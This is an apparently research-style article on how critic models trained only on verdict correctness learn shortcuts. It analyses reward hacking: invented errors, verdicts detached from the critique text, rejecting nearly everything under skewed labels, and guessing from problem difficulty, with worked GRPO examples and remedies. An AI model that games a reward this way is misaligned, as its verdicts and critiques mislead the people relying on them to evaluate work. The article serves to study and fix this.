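# Shortcuts that critic models learn when only their verdicts are rewarded

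## What the reward checks and what it leaves unchecked

A critic is a language model that reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes comments on the solution, and ends with a verdict, usually "correct" or "incorrect". The comments are the critique text. Many papers call such a model a verifier or a judge. The solutions usually come from another language model. The standard subject is mathematics, because a worked solution can be split into steps and ends in an answer that a program can compare with a reference.

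Companies train assistants such as ChatGPT by having people rate the model's answers and then making highly rated answers more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Critic models are meant to help on tasks where raters struggle to do so. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people working alone. The approach rests on the assumption that confirming a flaw somebody has pointed out takes less work than finding it.

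Two years later the same company tried this on code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which caught substantially more deliberately inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique. It is less clear how much such a critic helps the person using it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the results promising but mixed, since people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. McAleese and colleagues report that the pairs caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but flagged fewer nonexistent ones.

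Training needs critics because a program can mark a numerical answer but not a proof in ordinary prose, and even a correct number can come from flawed logic. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a critic on proofs that mathematicians had scored, and used the critic's scores as the reward for a second model that writes proofs. If the critic misses a gap in a proof, the second model gets full marks for an incomplete proof.

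### The training loop

CriticGPT learned from human ratings of critiques. Contractors planted a bug in a piece of code, wrote down what it was, and rated several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict their ratings, and its predictions served as the reward. Collecting the data took several months. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that critics that write out their reasons now mostly learn from an outcome reward, which is much easier to obtain and depends only on whether the verdict matches a known label.

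Heimdall, a critic for competition mathematics, has the simplest version. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, first had a reasoning model write 16 solutions to each problem. A program compared each solution's final answer with the reference answer and labelled the solution 1 or 0. The critic then received the problem and the solution, with an instruction to think step by step, verify the final answer, and put 1 or 0 on its last line. For a label y and a verdict y′ the reward was

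R(y, y′) = +1 if y′ = y, and −1 if y′ ≠ y.

Reinforcement learning then makes the critic's high-reward outputs more likely, the critic writes new critiques, and the cycle repeats. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Heimdall's share of right verdicts rose from 62.5 to 94.5 percent. The average reward depends only on the probability p that a verdict is right. It equals 2p − 1, so it rose from 0.25 to 0.89.

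Because proofs can be partly right, Shao and colleagues used scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The critic's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's, multiplied by a format reward that required certain set phrases and a score in the right place. The format reward makes sure that the critic writes a summary of issues, but it does not test whether the issues are real.

Two papers from October 2026 still used the plus-or-minus-one reward. *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) applied it to critics of coding agents, which are models that fix a reported software fault by editing files and running commands. Unit tests supplied the labels. Accuracy rose from 57 percent for the original model to 66 percent after fine-tuning on example critiques, and to 78 percent after reinforcement learning. Hu and Chong did not test whether the written analyses are coherent and grounded in evidence,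 and left that to future work. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same two values for a critic that predicts whether a proposed change to a machine learning program will improve it.

Teams often select the example critiques by verdict too. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, collected 1,885 critiques from GPT-5 and kept the 1,339 that had the right format and the right verdict. When Gemini 3.1 Pro failed sixteen times to predict how a change turned out, Bai and colleagues told it the outcome and had it write reasoning to fit. Such cases make up 23.9 percent of the pool from which they drew their fine-tuning and test examples, so their critic was trained on many of these analyses before it received any reward.

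### One number for every token

Shi and Jin used an older reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO. Most of the other teams used GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem and solution the critic writes a group of critiques, eight of them in the case of SWE-Critix. If critique i earns reward r(i), its advantage is

A(i, t) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards), for every token t of critique i.

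A token is a word or a piece of one. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that place next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. The right-hand side does not contain t. The opening words, the arithmetic, the accusation and the verdict therefore all receive the same number, whether or not what they assert is true. (Whether a team pays +1 and −1 or 1 and 0 makes no difference here, since the subtraction and the division cancel any shift or change of scale.)

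*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that gives a separate reward at the end of each reasoning step, so a token's advantage depends only on the rewards for its own step and later ones. Training a critic this way would require a way to score each step of its critique. Yang and colleagues say they reward only the verdict because such scoring is difficult.

### Five critiques of one wrong solution

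A shop cuts the price of a 40-dollar shirt by 25 percent and then adds 10 percent tax. What does the customer pay? The right answer is 33 dollars. Suppose a model hands in this solution:

1. 25 percent of 40 is 10, so the sale price is 30 dollars.
2. 10 percent of 40 is 4, so the tax is 4 dollars.
3. 30 plus 4 is 34, so the customer pays 34 dollars.

Step 2 taxes the original price when it should tax the sale price. The program compares 34 with 33 and labels the whole solution incorrect without checking step 2. Suppose the critic writes five critiques of the solution.

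| Critique | Critique text | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 1 is right. Step 2 is wrong: the tax applies to the sale price of 30, so it is 3 dollars, not 4. | incorrect | +1 |
| B | I get 33. | incorrect | +1 |
| C | Step 1 is wrong: 25 percent of 40 is 8, so the sale price should be 32. | incorrect | +1 |
| D | Step 1 is right. Step 2 is right. Step 3 is right. | incorrect | +1 |
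| E | This solution contains mistakes. | incorrect | +1 |

All five critiques receive a reward of +1, but only critique A would help someone repair the solution. Critique B is a case of re-solving, in which the critic worked out its own answer and compared it with the solution's. Critique C contains an invented error, and anyone who acted on it would spoil the only important step that was correct. Critique D ends in a detached verdict, one that does not follow from the text before it. Critique E could be written about any solution, and a critic that writes it about nearly all of them has reached verdict collapse.

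The model would learn nothing from these five critiques alone under GRPO, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Suppose the group also includes a sixth critique with the wrong verdict: "Step 1 is right: 25 percent of 40 is 10, which leaves 30. The other steps look fine too. Verdict: correct." It earns −1, so the six rewards have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.75. Each of the first five critiques gets an advantage of about +0.45, and the sixth gets about −2.24. Training now makes the false sentence "25 percent of 40 is 8" more likely and the true sentence "25 percent of 40 is 10" less likely, the latter by a much larger margin.

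One group proves little, and over many thousands of them much of this cancels out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the extreme case, where rewards are random and unconnected with the outputs, the gradient (the direction in which an update moves the model) averages out to zero, although single updates still move the model. By the same reasoning, training should not steadily reinforce or discourage a writing habit that has no bearing on whether the verdict is right. It does reinforce careful checking, but only to the extent that checking produces more right verdicts than the alternatives do. That advantage may be large on a hard proof, but there is almost none on the shirt problem, since any model able to check the three steps can also do the sum.

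### What step labels add

The label "incorrect" on the shirt solution is an outcome label, which covers the whole solution and is based on the final answer. A step label covers only one step. Step labels for the shirt solution would mark step 1 as right and step 2 as wrong.

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained critics on step labels from two sources. The first was PRM800K, a public collection of solutions whose steps people labeled by hand. For the second, they cut each wrong solution off after different steps and had a model finish it many times from each point. They labeled a step as the first error if every continuation from that step and from all later steps failed, while more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeeded. If the shirt solution is cut off after step 1, most continuations should reach the correct answer, 33. If it is cut off after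 step 2, when the tax has already been set at 4 dollars, they should all reach 34, which is wrong, unless one of them corrects the tax.

The reward in DeepCritic was still 1 or 0, but the critic had to give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none. Under this rule, critique A in the shirt table earns the reward for naming step 2, and critique C earns nothing because it names step 1. The other three critiques name no step, so the critics that wrote them would have to give a number. A critic that knew the solution was wrong but had not read it would have a one-in-three chance of picking the right step. Training with this reward raised DeepCritic's score, which combines accuracy on wrong solutions with accuracy on right ones, from 54.1 after fine-tuning to 67.1 with human labels and 63.5 with automatic ones. The human-labelled set was also nearly three times as large, so the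 difference between the two results is weak evidence about which kind of label is better.

Even so, the reward depends only on which step the critic names, not on the reason it gives. If step 2 is wrong, "Step 2 is wrong, because 10 percent of 40 is 5" would earn full reward, even though 10 percent of 40 is 4. Step labels also cost more, and many are wrong. *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of wrong annotations in PRM800K at about 20 percent.

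Outcome labels can be wrong in a way that a better comparison program can't fix. Suppose a second shirt solution also includes 4 dollars of tax, but then adds 30 and 4 and gets 33. The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer matches and the program labels the solution correct. The reward then penalizes good checking, since a critic that finds either mistake and rejects the solution earns −1, while one that accepts it earns +1.

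### Why a correct verdict is weak evidence

If half the solutions in the training data are correct, a critic that guesses at random matches the label half the time. Yang and colleagues contrast this with ordinary problem solving in their second-order rollout paper. A model that makes a mistake partway through a calculation rarely gets the right answer, but a critique full of mistakes still has an even chance of reaching the right verdict, in which case it receives the same reward as a sound critique.

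In a rough model where a sound critique always reaches the right verdict and an unsound one does so half the time, a right verdict only doubles the odds that the critique is sound. If one critique in five is sound, 60 percent of the verdicts are right, and two thirds of the critiques that earn the reward are unsound. By contrast, when a problem's answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and the alternative to sound work is blind guessing, a right answer multiplies the odds of sound work by a thousand.

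A critic that flips a coin stays at 50 percent accuracy, so averaging over many solutions will expose it. Averaging won't reveal that a critic is re-solving every problem, because such a critic is right nearly every time on problems it can solve.

Wang and colleagues tested whether released models that pick the better of two responses also give good reasons for the choice. They gave 19 models pairs of responses, had each model pick the better one and list its reasons, and counted how many of the human experts' reasons appeared in the list. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the better response about equally often, but o3-mini scored almost 50 percent lower on reasons. One task asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, within a limit of 100 characters. Both models agreed with the experts on which response was better. The o3 model noticed that the other response broke the limit and left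 out the product's name. The o3-mini model instead cited emoji, clear labels and the fact that the better response included a statement that it met the limit, and none of its reasons matched any of the experts' four. The measure is strict, since it gives no credit for a good reason that the experts did not list, and even the best models score only about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it is equally strict for both models, and this does not explain the gap between them.

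Verdicts can become less accurate along with the text, even though the reward checks them. Bai and colleagues found this in one case. They trained one critic to reason freely and another to compare the old program with the new one under each of a fixed list of criteria before giving a verdict of improve, tie or lose. After fine-tuning, the two were almost level, at 54.6 and 55.6 percent accuracy. After GRPO, the critic with the list rose to 60.7 percent, while the other fell to 40.3 percent. The Analyses from the free-reasoning critic had also grown shorter and come to rely on what Bai and colleagues describe as superficial shortcuts.

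## Label balance and critics that reject nearly everything

If nine out of ten solutions in the training data are wrong, a critic that always answers "incorrect" matches the label nine times out of ten. This requires no skill, and the critic can write just one sentence, like critique E in the shirt example ("This solution contains mistakes"). Several teams have seen critics reach this state, called verdict collapse, soon after reinforcement learning began.

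Labels are usually unbalanced because the solutions come from a language model whose success rate is seldom close to one half. In their work on second-order rollout, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B both to solve problems and to criticise the solutions. About 10 percent of its solutions were correct early in training, rising to about 45 percent late in training.

### Why a constant verdict pays

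An appendix to the same paper derives the effect. Let p be the share of correct solutions in the training data, P1 the chance that the critic accepts a correct solution, and P2 the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. A right verdict earns 0.7 and a wrong one earns nothing, so the expected reward is

E = 0.7 × (p × P1 + (1 − p) × P2).

Yang and colleagues assume that between one training step and the next a critic can trade one kind of accuracy for the other but can't improve both, so that P1 + P2 stays at some constant S. Replacing P2 with S − P1 gives

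E = 0.7 × ((2p − 1) × P1 + (1 − p) × S).

When p is below one half, 2p − 1 is negative, so the reward rises as P1 falls. Suppose a critic loses ten percentage points of accuracy on correct solutions and gains ten on incorrect ones. This adds 0.056 to its expected reward at p = 0.1 but only 0.007 at p = 0.45. The pressure to reject therefore lasted for the whole run but was eight times stronger at the start.

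| Critic | Expected reward at p = 0.1 | At p = 0.45 | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "incorrect" | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Gives the right verdict on 70 percent of each class | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Accepts 40 percent of correct solutions and rejects all incorrect ones | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The derivation shows which way the critic shifts, but not where it stops. If S stayed constant, a critic that started at 70 percent accuracy on each class would stop once it rejected every incorrect solution. It would still accept 40 percent of the correct ones, so it would be strict but not collapsed.

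Training can push a critic to reject every solution because reading a solution may not change which verdict is the better bet. Suppose 10 of 100 solutions are correct and the critic is 70 percent accurate on both classes. After reading them, it would judge 7 of the 10 correct solutions to be correct, but also 27 of the 90 incorrect ones. Only 7 of those 34 solutions, or 21 percent, are actually correct, so "incorrect" is still the better bet for each of them. For a critic that is equally accurate on both classes, reading changes the better bet only when accuracy exceeds 1 − p, which is 90 percent here. The best critic that Yang and colleagues trained from this model reached 78.6 percent on a balanced test. At p = 0.1, a critic with that accuracy would earn 0.55, less than it would by always answering "incorrect".

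### One bias shared by all verdicts

GRPO compares critiques of the same solution, which are all scored against the same label. Each group of critiques can therefore push the critic only toward acceptance if the solution is correct, or only toward rejection if it is incorrect. The mix of labels matters mainly because each update also changes how the critic judges other solutions.

In practice, an update on one item also changes the verdicts on others. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules, and whether a short program has a bug. They used the gradients to compute how far an update on one item moves the verdict on another. On one version of the logic task, before reinforcement learning, an update on an item of one class moved verdicts on the other class about as far as verdicts on its own class (the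 ratio was 1.03), as if training shifted a single bias toward one verdict. The updates from nine incorrect solutions then outweigh the update from one correct solution, and the critic moves toward rejecting the correct one too, whatever its text contains.

In the most extreme case, the training set contained only buggy programs. The model called 80 percent of correct programs correct before reinforcement learning, and none of them after 30 steps. This result comes from a single run.

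### Why a collapsed critic stays collapsed

When a critic gives the same verdict in every critique of a solution, every advantage is zero, as with the five critiques of the shirt solution. This is true even when the verdict is wrong. If eight critiques all reject a correct solution, each earns the lowest reward, and GRPO has no better critique to compare them with.

A nearly collapsed critic still accepts a solution occasionally. Suppose it rejects 99 percent of the time, whatever it reads, and writes eight critiques per solution. About 92 percent of these groups of eight then contain only rejections and give no signal. Most of the others contain one acceptance. If the solution is correct, that acceptance gets an advantage of +2.65 and each rejection gets −0.38, which pushes the critic strongly in the right direction. If the solution is incorrect, the signs are reversed. With nine incorrect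 solutions for every correct one, the critic gets nine strong pushes against accepting for each push toward it.

Larger groups help a little. At 99 percent rejection, a group of 4 includes an acceptance about 4 percent of the time, and a group of 16 about 15 percent. But a large advantage for a rare verdict is an unreliable signal, because the dissenting critique may have been a lucky guess. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in tasks with few possible answers, where GRPO rewards a lucky guess as highly as a reasoned answer and training drifts toward guessing. A critic's verdict has only two possible values. The paper's remedy replaces each group's own scale with a global one and rebalances right and wrong outputs. It improved results on mathematics problems with few possible answers and on search agents.

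Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) saw this stall in *StepWiser*, where they trained critics to judge a solution one step at a time and write four critiques per step. The critics, especially the larger one with seven billion parameters, soon put so much probability on one verdict that all four critiques of a step agreed. Performance stopped improving after about 200 training steps. In response, the team raised GRPO's cap on how far a token's probability can rise in a single update, from the usual 1.2 times its old value to 1.28 times. This lets the probability of a rare but correct verdict rise faster.

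Unanimous groups don't prove collapse, though. A critic that accepts every correct solution and rejects every incorrect one also produces them, and has nothing left to learn from those solutions. Telling the two cases apart requires counting verdicts separately for each label, because both produce zero-advantage groups. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a model that gave a decision with reasons but was rewarded only for the decision word. Almost at once, every output contained the right word, and 137 of 150 training steps carried no learning signal, even though the reasons could still have improved a lot.

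A critic can still learn to reject everything when each group mixes several solutions. *RL Tango* (2025) describes a solver and a separate critic that take turns in training. Each group holds five solutions to one problem, with one critique of each. At first most of the solutions were wrong, and under ordinary GRPO the critic quickly learned to answer "incorrect" every time, which the paper calls "a trivial but locally stable solution".

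Rejecting every solution can be stable because the updates from different critiques cancel out. Suppose four of the five solutions are wrong and the critic rejects all five. Ignoring any separate reward for format, the critiques earn 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the four correct critiques each get an advantage of +0.5 and the mistaken one gets −2. These advantages add up to zero, and all five critiques contain the same verdict. If an update on one solution carries over fully to the others, the four small pushes toward "incorrect" exactly cancel the large push away from it.

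### Collapse toward the majority label

The same arithmetic works in reverse, so a critic trained on mostly correct solutions should accept too many solutions, and the published cases fit this.

*Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method called Mirror-Critique. The team had a small model write critiques with the reference solution in view, kept those that ended in the right verdict, and fine-tuned a critic on them. They then trained the critic by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, using 16 critiques per solution. In one experiment, where about 75 percent of the solutions were incorrect, the critic quickly shifted toward the verdict "False" on everything. The team had removed the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so once all 16 critiques agreed, no term in the training objective could move the critic away from that verdict.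 Sampling correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers fixed the problem, and the reward and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose together through training.

In *StepWiser*, critics drifted toward accepting steps rather than rejecting them. Xiong and colleagues labelled each step automatically by having a model finish the solution 16 times from that point. Their simplest rule counted a step as right if at least one of the 16 attempts reached the correct answer. Under this lenient rule, 70.2 percent of steps passed for the smaller of their two models. In early experiments on such unbalanced data, critics could score well by answering "correct" most of the time. The team therefore discarded steps from the larger class until both classes were the same size.

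They later removed this balancing from the larger critic to measure its effect. For this experiment they used a stricter rule that compares the success rate after a step with the rate before it, which counted 56.5 percent of the steps as right. They tested on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. Its score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on incorrect ones, so a critic that accepts everything scores zero. Without balancing, the score fell from 60.5 to 47.9. Averaged over the benchmark's four parts, accuracy fell from 59 to 36 percent on incorrect solutions and rose from 63 to 73 percent on correct ones.

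The critic lost 23 points on one class and gained 10 on the other, a much worse trade than the even one in the derivation. Expected reward alone also doesn't easily explain the size of the loss. With 56.5 percent of the labels positive, a critic that always answers "correct" is right only 56.5 percent of the time, and a critic with any skill should do better. Xiong and colleagues report that training strengthened the initial tilt until it became unstable. It is unclear why such a slight excess of positive labels was enough, but the result suggests that teams shouldn't treat a 56 to 44 split as close enough to even.

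In another experiment, the same team made the critic give its verdict without any written analysis. Its ProcessBench score was again 47.9, but this time accuracy on correct solutions stayed at about 62 percent and the whole loss was on incorrect ones. The critic had become worse at finding errors without becoming more willing to accept solutions. Only the separate accuracies on correct and incorrect solutions distinguish this failure from the earlier one.

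The variety of examples may matter as well as their number. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) saw a critic that shared its weights with the solver reject nearly everything, and they attribute this to both. Incorrect solutions to a problem tend to vary more than correct ones, so the critic learns rejection from more varied examples. They prevented the collapse by making the two classes equal in size and switching from PPO to GRPO. Because they made both changes at once, it's unclear how much the balancing helped.

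### Balancing the data or the reward

The simplest remedy is to discard examples from the larger class, but this shrinks the dataset. If 75 percent of the solutions are incorrect, balancing the classes leaves half of the set, and if 90 percent are incorrect, it leaves a fifth. The loss hardly matters for outcome labels, which are easy to produce, but it does for step labels. Labelling for the larger *StepWiser* model took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors. If the larger class made up 70.2 percent of those labels, as it did with the smaller model, balancing would discard about two in five.

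Yang and colleagues compared two other remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. One of them leaves the data alone and changes the reward. Accepting a correct solution earns 0.35 ÷ p, and rejecting an incorrect one earns 0.35 ÷ (1 − p). At p = 0.1 these come to 3.5 and 0.39. The expected reward is then

E = 0.35 × (P1 + P2),

which no longer contains p. A constant verdict earns 0.35 and a critic that is right on 70 percent of each class earns 0.49, just as on balanced data.

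Their other remedy is a filter. The solver writes several solutions to each problem. If all of them are correct or all are incorrect, the filter drops the problem. Otherwise it keeps one correct and one incorrect solution, picked at random.

| Training data for the critic | Accuracy of verdicts (percent) | Accuracy of the same model as a solver (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of solutions | 74.9 | 57.3 |
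| Random sample, reweighted reward | 77.4 | 58.0 |
| One correct and one incorrect solution per problem | 78.6 | 59.3 |

Both remedies helped, and the filter helped more. But even the critic trained on a random sample didn't collapse, and it scored less than four points below the best version. In this run the share of correct solutions rose toward one half as the solver improved, so the incentive to reject weakened before it did much damage. The critic in the Mirror-Critique experiment did collapse, after training on a set in which about three quarters of the solutions were incorrect.

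The filter's 1.2-point lead over the reweighted reward is weak evidence that balanced data works better than a balanced reward, because the filter also changes which problems the critic sees. If the solver had a 10 percent chance of solving each problem and wrote five solutions to each, all five would be wrong for about 59 percent of the problems, and the filter would drop those problems. So the critic doesn't train on the hardest problems until the solver improves. But the filter also balances the labels within each problem, so a critic can't predict the label from how hard the problem looks, as it still could if the classes were only equal in size over the whole set.

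*$V_1$* (2026) uses a looser version of the same idea. Its critic sees two solutions at a time and trains on a pair only if at least one is correct. Yang, Guo and colleagues combined their equal sampling with a filter that kept only problems the solver got right less than 60 percent of the time. They wanted the critic to practice on correct solutions that most of the solver's other attempts contradict.

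Reweighting can cancel out under GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation removes any change of scale, so the weights have no effect if a group contains only critiques of one solution. They had an effect in the second-order rollout experiments because the team computed advantages over a mixture of critiques and solutions, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution. *RL Tango* avoids the problem by applying the weight after the division. It multiplies each advantage by a factor inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions with that label. In the example of five rejections, if the whole batch has the same four-to-one mix, the factor for the correct solution is twice as large as the factor for the others. The advantages then add up to −2 instead of zero (counting the common label's factor as 1), which pushes the collapsed critic away from "incorrect".

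Weighting also works for a critic that writes no critique. In *LaSeR* (2025), a model rates its own solution by the probability it assigns to one special token at the end. Giving the correct and incorrect classes equal weight in the training loss reduced the model's bias toward the more common label, and its accuracy at solving the problems stayed high.

### Paying more for one verdict

Sometimes a team wants a critic that leans toward accepting or rejecting solutions. Yang and colleagues tried a reward of 0.6 for accepting a correct solution and 0.8 for rejecting an incorrect one. Compared with equal rewards, this raised precision (the share of accepted solutions that are correct) and lowered recall (the share of correct solutions that the critic accepts). Swapping the two rewards lowered precision and raised recall.

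In expectation, rewarding the two verdicts unequally is equivalent to changing the label mix. On balanced data, a reward of 0.6 for accepting a correct solution and 0.8 for rejecting an incorrect one gives an expected reward of 0.3 × P1 + 0.4 × P2. A reward of 0.7 for either verdict gives the same result on data with 43 percent correct solutions. If a team balances its data but rewards correct rejections nine times as much, it recreates the p = 0.1 case, where rejecting everything is the better strategy.

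Bottman and Oblomkov show that a large reward for rejection can make critics worse at recognizing correct programs. In their code task, half of the programs were correct. The answer "correct" earned a fixed reward whether or not it was true, because tests can't prove a program right. The answer "buggy" earned a reward only if the critic also gave an input on which the program failed. They raised this reward until, at the model's initial success rate, answering "buggy" on a buggy program earned three times as much on average as answering "correct". After 100 steps, the two models they trained found 93 and 87 percent of the buggy programs, but they called only 45 and 52 percent of the correct programs correct, down from 80 and 74 percent before training. When "buggy" earned only twice as much, the models called 79 and 78 percent of the correct programs correct at the end of training.

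These false rejections never received any reward, because no input can expose a bug in a correct program. The models still rejected correct programs because updates from buggy programs also made the answer "buggy" more likely on correct ones. Combining balanced labels with a reward of zero for false rejections did not prevent this, though each result comes from one run per model.

Work from 2026 appears to rarely penalise false rejections directly. The nearest example is *ReCrit* (2026), which rewards a critic according to how a solution's correctness changes between the first attempt and the version revised after criticism. The critic earns a reward when a wrong solution becomes right, and a smaller one when a right solution stays right. It receives a penalty when a right solution becomes wrong, but only a small one when a wrong solution stays wrong, because *ReCrit* argues that a heavy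 penalty for unrepaired errors would teach the critic to change answers blindly. This scheme discourages false rejections that make a right solution wrong, but the critic loses nothing by complaining about a right solution that stays right.

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) penalises the opposite mistake, accepting wrong answers. Its critic did this too often under an equal reward, and a heavier penalty for false acceptance reduced the false positive ratio to a still high 0.6 or so. The penalty a critic needs depends on whether it already tends to accept or reject too much, and that tendency can change during a run as the solver improves.

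### Balanced training and a skewed world

A critic trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions learns to act as if half of all solutions were correct, which is often false in use. Suppose a critic judges 70 percent of correct solutions and 70 percent of incorrect ones accurately. If it reviews 1,000 solutions to hard problems, 100 of them correct, it accepts 70 correct solutions and 270 incorrect ones, so about four in five of the solutions it accepts are wrong. If the same critic, with the same accuracy, reviews 1,000 solutions from an excellent solver on easy problems, 900 of them correct, it rejects 270 correct solutions and 70 incorrect ones, so about four in five of its rejections are mistaken.

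The balanced test sets that Yang and colleagues used can't show this, and they put a strict critic at a disadvantage. The critic trained on a random sample scored 74.9 percent on equal classes. But if it leans toward rejection, as the derivation implies, it could do better than the critic trained on balanced data when most solutions are wrong.

How much the mismatch matters depends on what the verdict is for. When a critic supplies the reward for training a solver, the overall leaning matters less than one would expect. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), errors in such a reward scale the solver's training signal by

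J = 1 − (rate of false acceptances) − (rate of false rejections).

In the notation used above, J equals P1 + P2 − 1, so it doesn't depend on the share of correct solutions. A critic that is right on 70 percent of each class has J = 0.4. A collapsed critic has J = 0, so a solver would learn nothing from it, even if its accuracy on a skewed test set is high.

Choosing among several solutions to the same problem is also fairly safe, since a critic that is equally lenient toward all of them doesn't change their ranking. Yang, Guo and colleagues had their critic write 16 critiques of each of 16 solutions, and weighted each solution's vote by the share of critiques that accepted it. With a small solver, this raised accuracy across five benchmarks to 58.2 percent, from 55.7 percent with a plain majority vote.

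They also let the system decline to answer, which does depend on an absolute level of trust. They set a low threshold, so the system declined only when fewer than 20 percent of the critiques accepted the chosen answer. A correct answer scored +1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0, with the average multiplied by 100. On AIME problems the small solver was right only 11.9 percent of the time, far from the balanced mix the critic was trained on. The score rose from −60 with plain voting to −13.3 with the critic. Fine-tuning alone had reached only −53.3, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning on balanced data. With the larger solver and critic, however, the score on AIME was −26.7 both before and after reinforcement learning.

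A threshold of this kind is the natural place to correct for the real mix of correct and incorrect solutions. If a critic trained on equal classes puts the odds that a solution is correct at 7 to 3, but only one solution in ten is correct in use, the corrected odds are 7 to 27. The critic would have to be more than 90 percent sure before the correction to accept a solution. This requires a degree of confidence, which a single verdict doesn't give. The share of critiques that accept the solution is a substitute, but reinforcement learning tends to make critiques of the same solution agree, as in *StepWiser*. If a critic's shares are nearly all 0 or 1, moving the threshold changes few verdicts.

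False rejections also do more harm in some uses than in others. Xiong and colleagues used their balanced critic to check each step as a solver wrote it, and the solver got up to five new attempts at any step the critic rejected. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 73.3 to 79.0 percent. In this setup, a false rejection wastes some computation, but the solver usually writes another acceptable step.

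A critic that rejects nearly everything may reject the only good proof of an open research problem. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system that attempts such problems and uses a critic to review each draft. On almost all of the problems, the critic helped to keep wrong solutions out. On one problem, it rejected the solution at every stage, though human referees later judged that solution correct up to minor revisions. On another, it accepted a solution that rested on an unsupported technical claim. Making the critic stricter would make it less likely to accept flawed solutions but more likely to reject correct ones.

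## Guessing from the problem or the style of the solution

A data set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions can still reward a critic that ignores the solutions. This happens when the solver always gets easy problems right and hard problems wrong. In this example, a solver wrote four solutions to each of four problems.

| Problem | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Verdict guessed from the problem | Right verdicts |
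|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 15 percent of 80? | 4 | 0 | correct | 4 of 4 |
| Solve 3x + 5 = 20. | 4 | 0 | correct | 4 of 4 |
| In how many ways can dominoes tile a 4 by 10 rectangle? | 0 | 4 | incorrect | 4 of 4 |
| In how many ways can 10 people at a round table change seats so that nobody keeps a neighbour? | 0 | 4 | incorrect | 4 of 4 |

Eight of the sixteen solutions are correct, so a critic that always gives the same verdict scores 50 percent. A critic that accepts every solution to an easy-looking problem and rejects every solution to a hard-looking one scores 100 percent without reading any of the solutions.

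Real data are less extreme. If a fraction q of a solver's solutions to a problem are correct, the best guess from the problem alone matches the label with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. This guess is no better than chance when q is 0.5, but it is right 95 percent of the time when q is 0.95 or 0.05.

### How much the problem gives away

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained a model with eight billion parameters to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B had answered multiple-choice exam questions correctly. They evaluated the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so blind guessing gives 0.5. A predictor that saw only the question reached 0.735. Adding the letter of the chosen answer raised this to 0.810, and the full response raised it to 0.857. The question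 alone accounted for about two thirds of the improvement over chance. These predictors learned from labelled examples and wrote no critiques, but a critic rewarded only for its verdicts could learn to guess in the same way.

Difficulty may be harder to detect in mathematics. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations after it had read a trivia question but before it began to answer. The classifier predicted the model's success on other kinds of factual question, but did little better than chance on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. This shows a failure to transfer from trivia to arithmetic, whereas a critic trained on competition problems gets thousands of labels for that kind of problem, so it could still learn which ones the solver tends to fail.

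Pooling scores over many problems can hide this guessing completely. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows that any score based only on the question has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 among attempts at the same problem, because all of them get the same score. But most pairs in a pooled comparison come from different problems, so such a score can still do well there. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a score computed from each task's known failure rate reached 0.945 across AI agents' runs on many tasks, but 0.5 within a task. No critic would know the failure rates that precisely, so 0.945 is closer to an upper limit than to a realistic result.

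### The filter in Heimdall

Shi and Jin tried to keep the critic from judging solutions by the difficulty of the problem by filtering its training data. They took problems from competition websites and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, write 16 solutions to each. They kept only the final summary of each solution, not the long reasoning before it. Then they discarded every problem whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect, because they expected such problems to make the critic optimistic about easy problems and pessimistic about hard ones.

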